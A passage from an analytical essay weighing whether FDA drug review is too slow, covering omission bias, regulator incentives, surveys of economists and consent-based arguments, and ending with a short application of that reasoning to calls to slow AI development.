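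Even so, answers to these hypothetical questions are somewhat related to real behaviour. *Nudging Immunity* describes a study in which adults who showed more omission bias in a hypothetical vaccine decision were less likely to accept a free flu vaccination. It adds that this bias is not necessarily irrational and might survive careful reflection.

### How blame affects regulators

If people blame harmful acts more than harmful omissions, a regulator has reason to fear approving a bad drug more than delaying a good one. Critics of the FDA add that the victims of a bad drug are easier to identify than those of delay, whom the lawyer Sam Kazman called "invisible". *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction* gives the hypothetical example of reporters filming a boy in hospital after a new drug has made him ill, and interviewing his parents. Henry Miller, a former FDA official, gives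 the 1976 swine flu vaccine as a real example. The vaccine prevented flu but temporarily paralysed a small number of people, and the press and Congress attacked the officials who had allowed it.

The article also argues that wrong approvals correct themselves, because patients complain and doctors stop prescribing the drug, while nobody notices a wrong refusal. This is plausible for a drug that causes an unusual injury soon after patients take it. It is much less plausible for a useless drug, as the products sold before 1962 showed, or for a drug like Vioxx that makes a common illness more common.

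Experimental evidence suggests that blame changes decisions about drugs. Tetlock and Boettger (1994), in *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, asked people whether a drug should be on the American market, and made some of them feel accountable for their answers. Participants were least willing to accept risk when they felt accountable and the drug was not yet on sale. If such a drug had moderate or high risks, accountable participants were also more likely to delay the decision or pass it to someone else, even though the drug would save many more people than it would kill.

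The effect could be smaller among FDA reviewers, who have training and rules that the participants lacked, but reviewers also face real consequences. If attachment to the status quo is part of the explanation, we would expect officials to be slow to withdraw drugs as well as to approve them. The FDA's long hesitation over the liver drug Ocaliva fits that pattern, though a single case is weak evidence.

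Regulators can also be blamed for delay. Daniel Carpenter, who studied the FDA's deadlines, says in Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) that investors, financial analysts and patient groups criticise the agency when it misses one. The families of boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy are as visible as any victims of a bad drug. At a 2016 meeting on Exondys 51, a Duchenne drug, 52 speakers, most of them from patient groups, pleaded for approval, according to MDedge's *Do neurology patient advocacy groups wield too much power*. The advisers voted against the drug, but the FDA later approved it. In MedShadow's *Patient Advocacy Groups*, Debra Miller, who founded one of the patient groups, says the worst mistake would be to refuse a drug and find that it works "after we've lost a generation of boys".

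Sarepta, which makes Exondys 51, has given money to patient groups, so some of this pressure comes from the company. Officials may also hope to work in the industry later. Yang (2023) linked the careers of 724 FDA reviewers to 1,121 drug applications and found that supervisors who later moved to the industry had approved lower-quality drugs. These supervisors may have been lenient to win jobs, or companies may have preferred to hire people who were already lenient.

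The FDA's incentives therefore probably make it too slow when patients don't know that a drug is coming, and too quick when organised families and a company are both asking for approval. Making every review less strict would correct the first problem but worsen the second.

### What economists say

Critics of the FDA often claim that economists agree with them. *Quotations*, a collection of published statements about the agency, lists 35 economists who want it to loosen its control of new drugs or devices, including 20 who want it to do so significantly. The collection identifies only three exceptions.

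The list covers only economists who had published an opinion, and people who think a policy works reasonably well have less reason to write about it. At least seven of the 35, including Peltzman, Gieringer and Philipson, wrote studies or columns described in earlier sections, so their opinions are not independent of that evidence. Daniel Klein, who has collected many such judgements, is also on the list. In *Colleagues, Where Is the Market Failure?* (2008), he starts from the position that no market failure justifies the FDA's main restrictions. A market failure is a case where ordinary buying and selling serves people badly, for example because buyers can't judge what they are getting.

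By contrast, when Klein and Charlotta Stern surveyed members of the American Economic Association about FDA regulation, 48 per cent supported it strongly, 22 per cent supported it mildly and 14 per cent opposed it (Econlib, 2005). Briggeman (2015), in *Searching for Justification of the Policy of Pre-Market Approval of Pharmaceuticals*, also finds that many economists, perhaps a majority, support the policy, although most published judgements are critical. Both findings can be true, since an economist can support regulation and still want faster decisions.

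Klein and two colleagues then asked 305 health economists to explain, without anonymity, what market failure justifies requiring approval before sale. Only 44 took part, according to the abstract of *44 Economists Answer Questionnaire on the Pre-Market Approval of Drugs and Devices*. Healthcare Economist's *Do economists support FDA pre-approval of drugs* (2010) found no clear consensus in the replies. Respondents tended to think that the FDA increases knowledge about new drugs, and that letting doctors prescribe any new drug without FDA approval would be a bad idea. They were split on whether the United States should automatically accept drugs approved in Europe, Japan or Canada. The response rate was 14 per cent, so even a clear majority would have been weak evidence of what the other 261 thought.

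### The argument for looser review

Critics of slow review usually rely on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. A death from delay counts as much as a death from a bad drug.
2. Whoever forbids a treatment is responsible for the deaths of people it would have saved.
3. Deaths from delay outnumber deaths from wrong approvals.
4. Regulators should therefore loosen review.

People who reject the first premise can point out that a bad drug may kill someone who would otherwise have lived for decades, while delay leaves people to die of a disease they already had. But part of this difference is how much life each person loses, which life-years already measure. It also doesn't matter much that the victims of a bad drug can be named. When the FDA approved Vioxx, nobody knew which patients would have heart attacks, so both groups of victims were still anonymous. Someone who might end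 up in either group would want the policy with the lower total risk, and would count the deaths equally.

That reply is weaker when different people face the two risks. Faster approval of a painkiller may help patients who can't tolerate existing ones while endangering others who were managing well. Ritov and Baron's participants became much less reluctant to vaccinate when the vaccine killed only children who would have died anyway. They may have recognized that it is morally harder to justify harming one person to help another than to justify a risk people take for their own benefit. Tetlock and Boettger also caution that a choice can look irrational in one ethical framework and reasonable in another.

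The second premise depends on the difference between forbidding and failing to help. A government that doesn't pay for a drug trial fails to help patients, while one that bans the sale of a drug stops them from getting help that a company is willing to sell. The philosopher Jessica Flanigan defends a view of this kind in *Pharmaceutical Freedom* (2017). Patients may refuse life-saving treatment even when their doctors think the choice foolish, and Flanigan argues that the same respect for their judgement should let them take a drug that officials think too risky. She would have the FDA certify drugs and inform patients, but would remove its power to ban drugs.

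One objection to Flanigan's argument is that a right to refuse treatment protects people from having something done to their bodies, but does not entitle them to buy whatever they want. Flanigan can reply that she asks officials only to stay out of a voluntary sale. A harder objection to answer is that when the FDA holds back an untested drug, it usually isn't withholding a known cure. If the agency had good reason to doubt the drug, it is less to blame for the deaths than if it had withheld a known cure, even if the drug later turns out to work. The same standard should excuse a regulator who approves a drug on good evidence and later learns that it kills.

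Responsibility also varies with the cause of the delay. If a finished application sits unread because Congress won't pay for reviewers, the ban on selling the drug keeps patients waiting for no medical reason. During a trial, patients wait largely because no one yet knows whether the drug is safe and effective, which would be true even without a regulator. The United States also lets some seriously ill patients ask for experimental drugs before approval, and when the company refuses, the FDA is not what blocked access.

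Consent is the critics' best answer to worries about harm. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *FDA's Bad Medicine* argues that patients differ, and that only keeping a drug off the market takes the decision away from them and their doctors. For example, an approved device with an accurate label would have let each of the two groups of heart-failure patients do as it wished.

Meaningful consent requires information, however, and companies have less reason to produce it if they can sell without it. The economist F. M. Scherer asks in *Quotations* why the regulator could not require testing, publish the results and let doctors decide, though he admits that most doctors may be too busy to judge the data. Econlib likewise distinguishes the FDA's role in producing information from its power to ban, and suggests that people support the ban because they fear persuasive sellers. On that view,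 patients are like Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast before he heard the Sirens. The comparison fits patients who want the protection, but not the risk-tolerant ones, who never asked for it.

A patient's consent also cannot cover harm to others. Early sales can delay the trial that later patients need, as they did with the lymphoma drug Folotyn. Governments could pay volunteers or fund trials instead of banning sales, but somebody would have to make sure the trials finished. Antibiotics are a clearer case, because careless use breeds resistant bacteria that infect people who never took the drug. Flanigan accepts restrictions on antibiotics for that reason, so her argument would not give patients a right to buy synthecin.

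The third premise is true of some drugs and false of others, and the published death estimates are too uncertain to settle whether it holds in general. It also matters less than it seems. Suppose delay causes 3,000 deaths a year and wrong approvals cause 1,000. A reform that cut deaths from delay by a tenth and raised deaths from wrong approvals by half would save 300 people and kill 500. Critics have to show that a particular change would prevent more deaths than it caused, and comparing today's totals can't show that. Defenders of the FDA make the same mistake when they count only the deaths that approved drugs cause.

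The conclusion also goes wrong if loosening review means accepting weaker evidence. More reviewers or better-organised trials could reduce deaths from delay without adding deaths from error. Where only weaker evidence would save time, the argument is most convincing for patients who will soon die, have no good alternative and understand the risk. It gives almost no support for approving another blood-pressure drug sooner.

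In October 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen applied the argument to AI itself. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* says that slowing AI down will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and calls those deaths "a form of murder". The second premise has some force when a law forbids building an AI model, but a company that chose to pause would at most be failing to help. The number of deaths is also harder to estimate than for a drug that already exists. If AI produces more drug candidates than companies can test, slowing it by a year may delay cures by much less than a year. If AI can also shorten trials, the loss could be larger.

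Consent makes the biggest difference. A patient who takes an untested drug mostly risks their own life, whereas an AI system that helped someone spread a dangerous virus would kill people who had not consented to the risk. Flanigan's reason for restricting antibiotics would justify some restrictions on AI too, though not necessarily a general slowdown.
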